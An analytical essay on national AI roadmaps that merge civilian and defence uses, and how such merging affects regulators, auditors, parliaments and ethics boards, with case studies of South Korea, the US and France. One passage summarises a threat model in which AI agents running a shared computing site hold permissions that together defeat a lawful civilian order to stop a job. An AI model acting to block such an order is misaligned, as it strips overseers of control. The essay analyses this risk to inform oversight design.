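# National AI roadmaps that combine civilian, defence and internal security uses, and their effect on civilian oversight

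## What a combined AI roadmap is and who checks civilian AI

A national AI roadmap is a government's plan for how its country will develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), usually over five to ten years. Most governments write such plans for the economy, research and public services, but some include the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services in the same plan. On 30 March 2026, for example, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published *The Path to AI Development by 2030*, an invitation to comment on a draft strategy. The draft, *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, starts with defence, then applies the skills, computing capacity and data practices from that stage to government offices, schools and hospitals, and ends with exports.

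Combined AI roadmaps raise the worry that wartime habits of secrecy and speed may spread to civilian services such as hospitals and tax offices. Testing this requires knowing what a roadmap combines and who checked civilian AI before it was adopted.

### One document or two

A combined roadmap is a national AI strategy or action plan that sets goals for both civilian uses and defence or internal security uses. Internal security means policing, border control and domestic intelligence, and defence means the armed forces' own tasks. The alternative is to publish separate documents, as Britain did with its National AI Strategy in 2021 and the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Strategy in 2022.

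Combined roadmaps appear to be the minority. In its 2024 *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found that most national AI policies "exclude or barely touch upon security and defence applications". Only a handful had a section on them. UNIDIR wants states to write a strategy for AI in security and defence, partly so that the public can know what the state intends and question it. However, the steps it lists for drafting such a strategy include deciding whether to publish it. UNIDIR issued the final *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in October 2026.

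A government can classify a separate defence strategy, but it can hardly classify a plan for its schools, so a combined roadmap usually makes at least some defence goals public. However, the format is a poor guide to whether civilian and defence bodies actually share resources. Two ministries with separate strategies may rent the same data centre, and a single strategy may keep the army and the hospitals strictly apart.

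### Who checks civilian AI

Civilian oversight is the rules and bodies that check civilian AI, such as a model that a welfare office buys to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks.

Before the model goes live, the office may have to write an impact assessment, a documented study of how the system could harm people's rights or safety. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, several Ukrainian public bodies have taken up HUDERIA, a method for such studies from the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. The weakness is that the office that wants the model usually writes the assessment too, so its value depends on whether someone outside the office reads it and can send it back. An ethics board, a panel of experts and sometimes members of the public, can review the assessment, but most boards only advise, and the agency may ignore their advice.

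Regulators have stronger powers. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection authority, the independent regulator for personal data, can inspect premises, demand records, order an office to stop processing data and impose fines, although each member state decides whether fines apply to its public bodies. It has little authority over systems that don't use personal data, such as a model that forecasts bed use from hospital totals. An AI regulator examines the system itself. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, national authorities can demand technical documentation and, under certain conditions, source code, and can take a dangerous system off the market. Many countries have no AI regulator and leave AI to their existing regulators for health, finance or transport.

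A court can overturn a decision about a particular person and bind the government in future, but only if someone brings a claim, and that person has to know that a model played a part. National auditors choose their own subjects and can examine a whole programme, including its costs and results. However, they tend to arrive after the money has been spent, and they can seldom stop anything. Parliament has the widest powers, since it writes the law, votes on the budget and can summon the minister, but it has the least time to spend on any one system.

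These checks depend on one another. A claimant's lawyer uses the published impact assessment, and members of parliament use the auditor's report. If the welfare office stops publishing, several checks weaken at once, including some whose legal powers have not changed.

### Who checks defence and intelligence AI

Defence and intelligence agencies answer to other checkers, and most of the difference concerns who may know what.

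The oldest of these checks in international law is the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon or method of warfare. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and spare civilians, but not whether a model treats welfare claimants fairly. Much military AI, such as software for logistics or recruitment, is not a weapon and may never get such a review.

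An inspector general is an official inside a ministry or agency who has a mandate to investigate it. The US Department of Defense's inspector general also reports to Congress. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry that involves intelligence or operational plans, but Congress must then be told.

Closed parliamentary committees are the third check. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and of the two intelligence committees in the US Congress hear secret evidence and may not repeat it. The British committee sends its reports before publication to the prime minister, who can remove passages.

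An inspector with a security clearance may see more of a system than any data protection authority, so these bodies are not inherently weak. The difficulty for a combined roadmap is the gap between civilian and closed oversight. Police software usually falls under civilian rules with special provisions, domestic intelligence falls largely under closed rules, and many AI and data protection laws exempt defence or national security systems. If a health ministry, a police force and an army all adapt the same model, each may have a competent checker for its own part while nobody is responsible for the whole.

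### What governments share

Governments can pool computing infrastructure, funds and models, and the three bind civilian and security users together to very different degrees.

Shared compute means publicly funded AI chips or data centres that are open to several kinds of user. A hospital and an army can run separate jobs on the same machines with little connection between them. The connection becomes closer when the security user's needs begin to determine how the site is run, for example if the operator restricts who may enter or stops publishing who gets computing time.

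Shared funds are budgets or grant programmes that pay for both civilian and security work. Their effect depends largely on whether a civilian project must show a dual-use purpose (one that serves both civilian and military or security ends) to win money, and whether the accounts separate civilian from security spending. Without that breakdown, an auditor cannot tell how much went to each.

Civilian, defence and internal security uses are tied most closely when they share a model. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. A sovereign model is one that a country builds at home, usually with state support, to depend less on foreign suppliers. Anything that goes into the base model, including datasets, biases and security flaws, can pass to every downstream user. Sharing a model also makes repurposing easy, which means using a system, model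 or dataset for something other than what its makers built it for or its reviewers approved. For example, an impact assessment for an AI tutor in schools does not cover a targeting assistant that runs on the same weights.

The IT Ukraine Association, an industry body, describes Ukraine's plans for a state "AI Factory" and a national language model. The government would build the factory with the chipmaker Nvidia to serve defence, education and the public sector.

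### Four ways in which oversight can weaken

Weakening of oversight is a measurable loss in one of four things: coverage, information, independence or resources.

Coverage is the set of systems that an oversight body may examine. It shrinks when a government moves a border-control database from the interior ministry to an intelligence agency that the data protection authority cannot examine, or when lawmakers widen an exemption. The evidence for such a change is in statutes and in lists of the systems covered before and after it.

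Information means what the oversight body can see of the systems still within its remit. A regulator may keep full legal authority over a hospital model but lose access to its training records because the supplier has a defence contract and now treats them as secret. Signs of this include refused requests, unpublished assessments and blacked-out contracts.

One can judge whether an oversight body has lost independence by who appoints its head, who can dismiss them, and who sets its agenda. The clearest case would be a regulator that must report to the same board responsible for deploying AI quickly.

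A regulator's resources are its staff and money. If the number of systems doubles while its budget stays the same, it has half as much to spend on each, but this reduction does not appear in its accounts.

All four definitions describe a loss, so applying them requires an earlier level or a fair comparison. A data protection authority that never had power over the army does not become weaker when the army buys a chatbot. The draft strategy from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation lists limited institutional capacity for supervising AI regulation among the country's main threats. This describes the starting point and is not evidence that combining defence and civilian plans weakened oversight. The four measures can also change separately. A new AI regulator with a large staff would add resources, but a wide exemption could still leave it few systems to examine.

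### Five questions for any strategy

The same five questions can go to every national strategy, whatever its length or style.

1. Who chairs the board that steers it? A digital minister, a president's office and a national security adviser will put different things on the agenda, and the chair often decides who else gets a seat.
2. What does the government pool: compute, funds, models, or none of them? Many strategies contain a general phrase about synergy between sectors and no shared asset at all.
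3. Who reviews the civilian uses? The answer should be a named body with a power it can use against the ministry that runs the system. A promise of responsible AI does not count.
4. What is exempt? The wording matters more than the existence of a clause. An exemption for systems that serve *only* military purposes leaves dual-use systems inside the law, while one for anything relevant to national security may take out a good deal of civilian infrastructure.
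5. In what order do defence use, civilian use and binding law arrive? In Ukraine's draft, voluntary codes and other soft law come first, and the government aligns its legislation fully with the EU's AI Act only between 2027 and 2030. If systems are in daily use before the law exists, regulators have to argue for removing something on which an office already depends.

A strategy states what a government intends, so the answers describe its plans. Finding out whether the regulator then lost anything requires contracts, budgets and case records.

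### Which countries count as hybrid regimes

Oversight depends on the kind of state it operates in. The countries with relevant roadmaps range from old democracies to what analysts often call hybrid regimes, which hold elections but whose institutions fall short of democracy. Whether a country is classified as a hybrid regime depends on the index used.

*Democracy Index 2025* (2026), by EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. It classes those above 8 as full democracies, those above 6 as flawed democracies, those above 4 as hybrid regimes and the rest as authoritarian. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by Freedom House, a Washington research and advocacy group, gives countries up to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, with a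 maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It sorts them into Free, Partly Free and Not Free.

| Country | EIU, 2025 | Freedom House, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 9.08, full democracy | Free |
| Netherlands | 8.93, full democracy | Free |
| Japan | 8.85, full democracy | Free |
| United Kingdom | 8.34, full democracy | Free |
| France | 8.05, full democracy | Free |
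| South Korea | 7.75, flawed democracy | Free |
| United States | 7.65, flawed democracy | Free (81 of 100) |
| Serbia | 6.30, flawed democracy | Partly Free |
| Ukraine | 4.79, hybrid regime | Partly Free |
| Türkiye | 4.26, hybrid regime | Not Free (32 of 100) |

The European Union as a whole has no label in either index, though its member states average 90 out of 100 in Freedom House's scores.

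Serbia is hard to classify. EIU calls it a flawed democracy and raised its score slightly for 2025. Freedom House took 3 points off for the same year, because the authorities withheld pay and contracts from teachers who joined anti-corruption protests and the police used excessive force. Different methods may partly explain this. EIU counts political participation in a country's favour, and it found that protests lifted that score in South and Southeast Asia even as government there worked less well. The "hybrid" label for Serbia comes from a different Freedom House series, *Nations in Transit*, in which Smeltzer and Karppi defined hybrid regimes as "those with a mix of autocratic and democratic features". *Serbia’s democracy score downgraded by Freedom House due to 2023 elections* (European Western Balkans, 2024) reports that the 2024 edition put Serbia in that group, with 3.61 on a scale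 from 1 to 7. Freedom House now marks that edition as the final one, so anyone who calls Serbia a hybrid regime today is relying on a judgement about 2023.

Freedom House rates Türkiye more harshly than EIU does. JAMnews' *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free' in updated Freedom House report* gives Türkiye's score as 32, which makes it Not Free and puts it well below Ukraine. The two organisations roughly agree on Ukraine. Freedom House rates the United States and South Korea as Free, while EIU classes them as flawed democracies, mainly because EIU reserves its top category for fewer countries.

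A country's single label also obscures differences between individual checks on government, such as those between American regulators and judges, who were in quite different positions that year. EIU cut the American score for the functioning of government to 5.71, the lowest since the index began, and noted that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had opened 39 investigations into possible breaches of the law. EIU credited the courts with limiting the fall in the overall score to 0.2 points.

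These indexes are a poor way to explain weak oversight because they partly measure it. An index that gives higher scores for courts and transparent government will rank a country with weak regulators lower from the start. EIU also counts the mixing of civilian and military authority against a country. It marked Pakistan down over an investment council whose committee includes the army chief and which granted officials legal immunity and regulatory exemptions. If combined roadmaps turn out to go with weaker oversight in hybrid regimes, some of that link will come from how the analysts built the scores. Ukraine is also at war, so any gap between its regulators and those of France may be due more to the war than to the type of regime.

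## Arguments that sharing weakens or strengthens oversight

A regulator can lose powers, information or staff for reasons unrelated to a combined roadmap, such as a budget cut or a change of government. Attributing the loss to the roadmap requires showing how sharing led to it. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several ways this could happen, and there are also reasons to think that sharing could extend civilian oversight. Most of this work argues from theory or analogy, and little of it examines actual roadmaps.

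### The defence label

Many AI laws exempt systems built for defence or national security, and complying with those laws costs money. A developer with both civilian and defence customers therefore has a reason to present a product as a defence system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that making a system comply with the EU's AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for breaking the Act reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm facing both compliance costs and fines does best to obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, which legal scholars call "avoision". Japan did something similar when it killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

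Yew and colleagues analyse exemptions for research and open-source software, so applying their reasoning to defence is an inference. They also found little documentation of firms behaving this way under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote.

In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) warned that systems the Act would ban could come back as tools used exclusively for national security. The government, rather than the developer, applies that label. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that national security exemptions leave many state uses of biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessment largely unregulated. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University points out in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian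 Life* that some European companies develop military AI and also sell to the police.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an exempt system can later reach civilian users without the usual review. A defence label helps a developer only if this is true. If the exemption lapses when a hospital buys the software, the developer has only postponed the review.

### When officials cannot tell which use is which

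A regulator who wants to challenge a defence label has to establish what the system is for. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, explains why this can be hard even when the technology is well understood. Kot calls the ease of telling military from civilian uses "distinguishability" and argues that it depends partly on how a country organises its economy. The more private firms must serve the state's aims, the more easily a government can press them to divert a technology to military use. A civilian product is also more likely to end up with the army when the civilian and military industries rely more on each other.

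Kot tests this on American export controls against China, tracing the controls and China's integration of its civilian and military sectors from the 1990s onward. Kot expects the controls to tighten as integration increases. One sign of integration is a national strategy with a high-level body to coordinate it. China's policy of military-civil fusion is an example, and it comes close to the definition of a combined roadmap.

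However, the thesis is about what foreign officials believe, and a domestic regulator is better placed than they are because it can demand contracts and inspect premises. The thesis also draws on only one country, as Kot acknowledges. Kot cites research that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does, even though American officials treat China's fusion policy as abnormal. If that is right, a country can integrate the two sectors thoroughly without a single plan, and a combined roadmap may be weak evidence of how hard a regulator's job is.

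War makes it harder still to separate civilian from military uses. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted ships' cargo into goods used only in war, goods with both military and civilian uses, and goods unlikely to be used in war. Governments dropped these categories at the outbreak of the world wars, because in a total war almost any import frees resources for the army. Ukraine's officials face a similar problem with drones, maps and mobile phone data.

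### Secrecy that follows the model

A supplier's defence contract can prevent the regulator from seeing a hospital model's training records. The secrecy may begin earlier, with the base model, if the developer trained it on classified material. The regulator may not even learn which rules apply to the supplier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often regulate AI in those fields through unpublished documents, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

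Commercial suppliers also refuse to disclose training data, citing trade secrets. The defence connection matters only if it keeps more information secret than an ordinary contract would, or if it lets the supplier refuse disclosure on grounds that a court will not examine.

Secrecy can also affect the universities whose researchers test public systems and advise regulators. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which tempts governments to control civilian research. When a university laboratory takes on defence work, security rules may determine what it can publish, whom it can hire and which foreign partners it can have. They cite American proposals to place military AI centres in universities and existing export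 controls on AI hardware, which they expect governments to extend to software. They do not count withheld papers or cancelled partnerships, so their argument is a forecast supported by some examples.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also raise a legal point about shared data centres. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, and it is unclear how this applies to computing sites and models that serve both civilian and military users. The risk of attack could give the operator of a shared site a respectable reason to conceal who uses it, even from auditors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose separating civilian from military staff, models, infrastructure and money, and disclosing military funding. They also suggest review boards like those that already vet biosafety and research on human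 subjects.

### Boards that judge their own projects

Combined roadmaps often have a board that sets targets for defence AI and also writes the ethical principles for all AI. The board benefits when a project launches and is blamed when it is late, but the harm from a bad system falls on people who have no part in the board's decisions.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risk and elected decision-makers should decide how much is acceptable. He also observed that autocratic governments and military organisations give most weight to risks to society as a whole, whereas democratic governments also weigh the risk to each individual. A model that wrongly cuts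 off a few hundred people's benefits looks tolerable when judged mainly by the risk to society, but much less so when the risk to each individual also counts.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies that want to set their own safety thresholds, not government boards. Their reasoning also applies to boards because, as they note, military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. They acknowledge that civilian standards can also set precedents for military ones. A health ministry that approves its own diagnostic software has the same conflict of interest with no military involvement, so a combined board should be compared with a purely civilian one.

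### Calling AI a security matter

Securitisation theory is about the political use of the word "security". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in full in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In Baele and Thomson's summary, in *Securitization Theory*, a leader declares that something threatens the survival of the nation or another valued object. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Wæver thought this had "anti-democratic effects" and preferred to return issues to normal bargaining.

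Applied to AI, the theory implies that a minister who presents a language model as a condition of national survival will get it with fewer questions about bias in schools. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes this case for the United States, arguing that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of survival. The paper cites AI companies' submissions to the federal government's AI Action Plan, including Amazon's, which tied national security to open markets. These submissions show that companies tried the argument, but not whether officials accepted it and dropped rules as a result. The theory allows that an attempt to present an issue as a matter of survival can fail.

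Governments may gain something by treating a health problem as a security matter. In 2014, Barack Obama made Ebola a national security priority and set up a military command centre in Liberia to support civilian relief. Stefan Elbe, who studied the security language around HIV/AIDS, found that it can bring attention and money but also moves decisions from civil society towards military and intelligence bodies.

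Other scholars dispute how much harm securitisation does. Paul Roe thinks critics have exaggerated it, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitisation is morally right. A country under invasion would presumably meet some of them. The evidence is also weak, since studies in this field rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyse.

Some later theorists emphasise routine practices, such as linking security databases with ordinary ones, more than speeches. Officials can link databases without a minister declaring an emergency, so this version of the theory is close to the idea of function creep.

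### Tools that spread

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system beyond its first purpose. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. For example, a city might buy number-plate cameras for parking, then share the data with the police to find stolen cars, and later to track a suspect's friends. Each step looks small, and the overall change never gets the debate it deserves.

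An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that Koops's account makes function creep sound like an exception, when the ability to take on new functions is core to algorithmic systems. If Koops is right, a regulator should watch for changes in a system's purpose and call for a review when one occurs. If the essay is right, the regulator should assume from the start that the system will spread to new uses, and approve it only for listed uses with an end date. The essay seems closer to the truth for foundation models, since developers build them to be adapted.

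A combined roadmap may reduce function creep in Koops's sense, which requires the change in use to be imperceptible. If a government announces in advance that one language model will serve both the army and the schools, it is still repurposing the model, but it is doing so openly, and parliament can debate the plan.

### How sharing could help

*Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, calls the boundaries of defence exemptions "porous" at best. Cheverton spent fifteen years in Britain's Ministry of Defence, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper. It describes three ways civilian rules reach exempt users. Rules for general-purpose models change what suppliers offer, so armies buy products that civilian law has already shaped. Courts may read civilian law in ways that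 limit security agencies, for example in domestic counterterrorism or questions of liability. Compliance also adds costs that someone in the supply chain has to pay.

Cheverton treats these as risks to defence, but they benefit civilian oversight because they let a regulator influence systems it has no legal power to inspect. In nearly all of the examples, civilian rules affect defence. Influence could also run the other way, because the paper advises the defence community to press its views in debates on civilian regulation, and legislators who listen may write looser rules for everyone. The paper also recommends that military technical standards match civilian ones as far as possible, which would do less harm to civilian oversight and might help it.

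A model shared between defence and hospitals might already have undergone military tests, but these check whether a system performs reliably in military use, so even a strict test would reveal little about errors in patient notes. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a review of autonomous weapons, but according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it does not define which model updates are large enough to need a new review. British guidance from 2024 proposes outside audits and certified operators but, they say, is not binding. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is working on a certification standard, but NATO cannot enforce it.

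A stronger argument for sharing is that a single coordinating body can see risks that separate ministries miss. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) supports part of this argument with a threat model of a computing site that AI agents, programs that act within set permissions, help to run. Each agent's permissions look safe when reviewed alone, and so does each emergency power that a different office approves. Together, some of these permissions and powers can defeat a lawful civilian order to stop a job. The authorities could then keep their legal powers, and even own the machines, but be unable to use that control. Sahoo and Shenk worked the model out by hand for one small design, ran no experiment, and make no claim about how often such failures happen or about political outcomes.

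The result supports a single review of the whole site but not a single operator, because civilians also need a way to intervene that the site's own systems cannot block. A coordinating board that both runs and reviews the shared site would provide the single review, but not that way to intervene.

Small states have a simpler reason to share, since they can't afford two data centres, two language models and two teams of evaluators. Their alternative to a shared domestic model may be a foreign one, about which the regulator knows even less. This is a good argument for sharing machines, but it does nothing for oversight unless some of the savings reach the regulator. The draft strategy from Ukraine's digital ministry already lists weak supervisory capacity as a threat.

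### What evidence would settle it

Most of these mechanisms leave traces in contracts, budgets or parliamentary records.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence label | An exempt system reaches civilian users without the usual review | Systems that move to civilian use go through full review |
| Secrecy | A supplier cites a defence contract to refuse a regulator's request | The regulator gets as much from defence suppliers as from commercial ones |
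| Self-judging board | The board never stops a project that it sponsors | It stops its own projects about as often as outside reviewers do |
| Securitisation | Parliament holds fewer hearings once ministers invoke survival | Ministers invoke survival and parliament still amends the plan |
| Function creep | New uses appear with no new impact assessment | Uses spread just as fast where governments keep the sectors apart |
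| Civilian rules shape defence products | Armies buy the version built to civilian rules | Suppliers sell armies a version without the civilian safeguards |
| Defence testing | Military testers report a fault to the civilian regulator | Results stay secret or cover only military tasks |
| Coordinating body | It catches a risk that each ministry had passed | It reviews each ministry's projects separately |
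| Small-state savings | The regulator gains staff or test equipment | The money buys machines and the regulator's budget stays flat |

A single case can show that a mechanism exists, but not that combined roadmaps make it more common.

### Which arguments depend on the regime

Securitisation theory depends most on the type of regime, because it describes an issue leaving ordinary democratic debate, and some countries have little such debate to begin with. Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan, objected that the theory treats European ideas of state and society as universal. Juha Vuori, writing on China, thought it could still work outside democracies if scholars changed their idea of who the audience is and what counts as extraordinary. One would therefore expect a smaller visible loss of debate in Türkiye than in Canada, because Türkiye starts with less of it.

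The labelling argument may instead apply most where the civilian law is strict and the regulator enforces it, as in much of the EU, because developers there have the most to gain from an exemption. In a state with no AI law, or one that nobody enforces, developers have no rules to avoid. Kot's argument about firms that must serve the state depends more on economic control than on elections, so it could also apply to a democracy whose government owns its main AI supplier.

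Secrecy, function creep and badly combined permissions arise from contracts and software, so they could occur in any state. A board can also end up judging its own projects in any state, though a court or parliament that can overrule it limits the damage. The benefits of sharing depend on local conditions. Civilian rules shape military products only if they govern a large market, which favours the EU over Serbia, while the savings matter most to small or poor countries. A coordinating body is useful only if its members can report bad news without losing their jobs, which is harder to count on in a hybrid regime.

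Even when an argument holds in every country, the evidence for it will not be equally available. Journalists, courts and auditors uncover function creep and refused requests, and they work more freely in the Netherlands than in Türkiye. A simple count of known cases could therefore make the better-supervised country look worse.

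## The strategies of South Korea, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada

All five governments have published strategies, which can be compared more evenly than case reports. South Korea puts civilian and defence goals in one plan under one committee. The United States has a combined plan and a separate military one. France began with a combined report and then divided the work. The United Kingdom and Canada each have a separate defence strategy that refers to the civilian one.

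### South Korea's single plan

On 25 February 2026 South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee approved the AI Action Plan for 2026–2028, which it published in Korean as *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The plan's twelve areas include computing, schools, industry, culture, defence and an "AI basic society", in which everyone shares the benefits of AI. It contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, which ministries must carry out by set dates. Jin-ho Lee reported for the news site DigitalToday that the plan is statutory under the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, so the recommendations carry more weight than the word suggests.

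The science ministry leads 121 of the plan's recommendations, the defence ministry 23 and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) 10. Defence and intelligence together lead about a tenth of the total.

President Lee Jae-myung chairs the committee, which formed eight subcommittees when it began work in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*. The chair of the defence and security subcommittee attended a meeting in November 2025 at which officials went through the plan's defence tasks, according to the South Korean Defense Ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025). The committee approved those tasks three months later. Its first site visit to put the plan into practice was to Hanwha Aerospace, an arms manufacturer. DigitalToday reports that committee members discussed a model in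 which companies propose new weapons and ways of fighting to the army.

The plan calls for fast action because South Korea expects its standing forces to shrink from 450,000 to 350,000 by 2040, and because AI changes every three to six months while a traditional weapons purchase takes more than ten years. The defence ministry therefore has to reform procurement, field AI systems in non-combat roles by the end of 2029 and in combat by the end of 2030, and help make the country one of the four largest arms exporters by 2030.

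### What the Korean plan pools

South Korea plans to share computing capacity, data and a model. The defence ministry intends to open an AI data centre for both military and civilian use by the end of 2028, and to add military-only capacity by the end of 2030. In a separate cloud zone, planned for the end of 2027, defence contractors and AI start-ups would train and test systems on military data and shared chips. Only domestic organisations may use that data. The defence ministry also has to work out with the health ministry how to combine and use the armed forces' medical records.

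The closest connection between civilian and defence uses in South Korea is the sovereign model, a home-built foundation model that the science ministry is funding for public administration, education, medicine and care. Under the committee's plan, the health ministry will build an open-source medical model on it, and the defence ministry will build a defence model on it by the end of 2027. Contracts are better evidence of progress than the plan. The health ministry is supposed to press for safety, fairness and lack of bias while the base model is still being developed. The defence ministry has to set up its own tests and certification, and a way to return to an earlier version when the model fails. Each use has a competent checker, but neither task requires one ministry to tell the other about a fault in the shared model, and nobody is responsible for the whole.

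The plan sets more specific limits on the intelligence service (NIS) than on most agencies. On AI security in the private sector, the NIS may act only when the responsible ministry asks for help. In the public sector, it may deal only with matters that affect national security. It must also report its AI work and budget to the National Assembly. However, the NIS also leads a project to build a "red-teaming" system by mid-2027, which will test public-sector AI by attacking it to find weaknesses. The tests cover privacy as well as safety, and the data protection authority is a partner in the project. The NIS may well have better hackers than the data protection authority, so its involvement could improve the tests. But oversight would be weaker if the NIS decided which results the authority may see, and the plan does not specify who decides this.

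### Trust and rights in the Korean plan

The science ministry must rewrite the country's 2020 AI ethics standards after consulting experts and the public, and the committee gives final approval. The same committee promotes the defence model, and by September 2026 it had built a system for evaluating each ministry's AI policies. It fits the description of a board that judges its own projects, and its defence subcommittee adds members who have a reason to want those projects to move quickly.

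Other provisions should widen public involvement. The science ministry has to publish a study of AI's social effects every year, open a platform for public debate and run at least five projects in which citizens help shape policy by the end of 2026. On the day it approved the plan, the committee also announced that it would create an AI democracy subcommittee. DigitalToday reported 559 public comments on the draft.

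The plan puts most pressure on the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority. By the end of 2026, the commission must seek a change in the law to let developers train AI on personal data without first disguising people's identities, provided the use passes a prior review and the data stays in a secure cloud. It must also create a fast track that lets applicants follow their case and gives them a result within 30 days, or 15 if there has been a similar case. This affects the regulator's independence, because a committee under the president sets both the content of a reform and the pace of decisions.

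South Korea's plan loosens civilian rules for the sake of industry, not defence. It justifies the change with medical AI and self-driving cars, and a purely civilian roadmap could have contained the same clause. The same is true of its approach to the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The committee first considered postponing the law, but settled for later amendments because a postponement would have needed parliament's agreement.

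The committee's first-year report allows a rough check on which goals moved fastest. According to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026), by September 2026 the committee had set up a catalogue of defence data and shared it with some companies as a trial. The plan had allowed until mid-2027 to finish it. The comprehensive plan against AI-enabled crime and the five defence AI hubs were both due by June 2026 but were still to come. The dates therefore don't show that defence tasks consistently went first.

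### The United States: a combined plan and a separate one

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also a combined roadmap, covering industry, civilian agencies and the armed forces. Its signatories were President Trump's science adviser, his AI adviser and Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser. It recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. This would be looser than South Korea's arrangement, because it would take effect only in a crisis and the computers would stay in private hands.

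The Trump administration kept one important civilian safeguard but dropped others. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, agencies must still test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before they use it, though the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes as requiring testing, accountability and risk assessment across federal agencies. The Action Plan directs the national standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risks, and calls for a review of consumer protection cases that might burden AI companies. It proposes no independent regulator for civilian AI.

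Grantland and colleagues describe this as a shift from regulation to integration and note the same shift abroad. The Action Plan says that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome rules, and the United States did not sign the 2026 declaration of an international summit on responsible military AI. The American record is weak evidence about the effects of combined roadmaps, because an administration that wanted less regulation everywhere would probably have cut the same rules in a purely civilian plan.

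The armed forces also have their own strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" department that uses AI in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and promises to "unleash experimentation". The administration then returned to the combined format in August 2026 with a technology strategy. *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026) discusses that strategy and its implications for China and the future of AI.

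In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, who answers mainly to the intelligence committees of Congress. These committees work largely in secret. Placing the task force under the director is sensible if it deals only with threats from foreign AI. But if it also begins to coordinate AI in welfare or health agencies, the members of Congress who normally question those agencies would learn less about the decisions behind their software. The announcement by itself takes no power away from a civilian body.

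### France: one list, then two tracks

French AI policy began with a March 2018 report that covered both civilian and defence uses. A team under Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, advised the government to concentrate on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. The first phase of the national strategy that followed was mainly for research, and the second was mainly for training and spreading AI through the economy.

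France's armed forces ministry wrote its own AI strategy. Grantland and colleagues cite a 2019 report in which the ministry's task force argued that failing to adopt AI would mean missing a major technological turning point. In 2024 the ministry created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which coordinates projects from signal jamming to maritime surveillance and has bought a powerful supercomputer. The government has said it will invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. France therefore has separate military computing, but AMIAD also works with Mistral, a French AI company that sells models to civilian customers too.

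France also has separate ethics committees for defence and civilian matters. The defence ethics committee, which the armed forces minister set up in 2020, advises the minister on matters such as autonomy in weapons. A pilot committee alongside the national bioethics committee took on civilian digital ethics, and the government made it permanent in 2024. Both committees only advise. The separation protects the civilian committee, because no general or defence minister sits above it, but it causes problems when a system crosses from one sector to the other. For example, a language model adapted for both the navy and hospitals could go before either committee, and neither has a clear duty to examine the base model.

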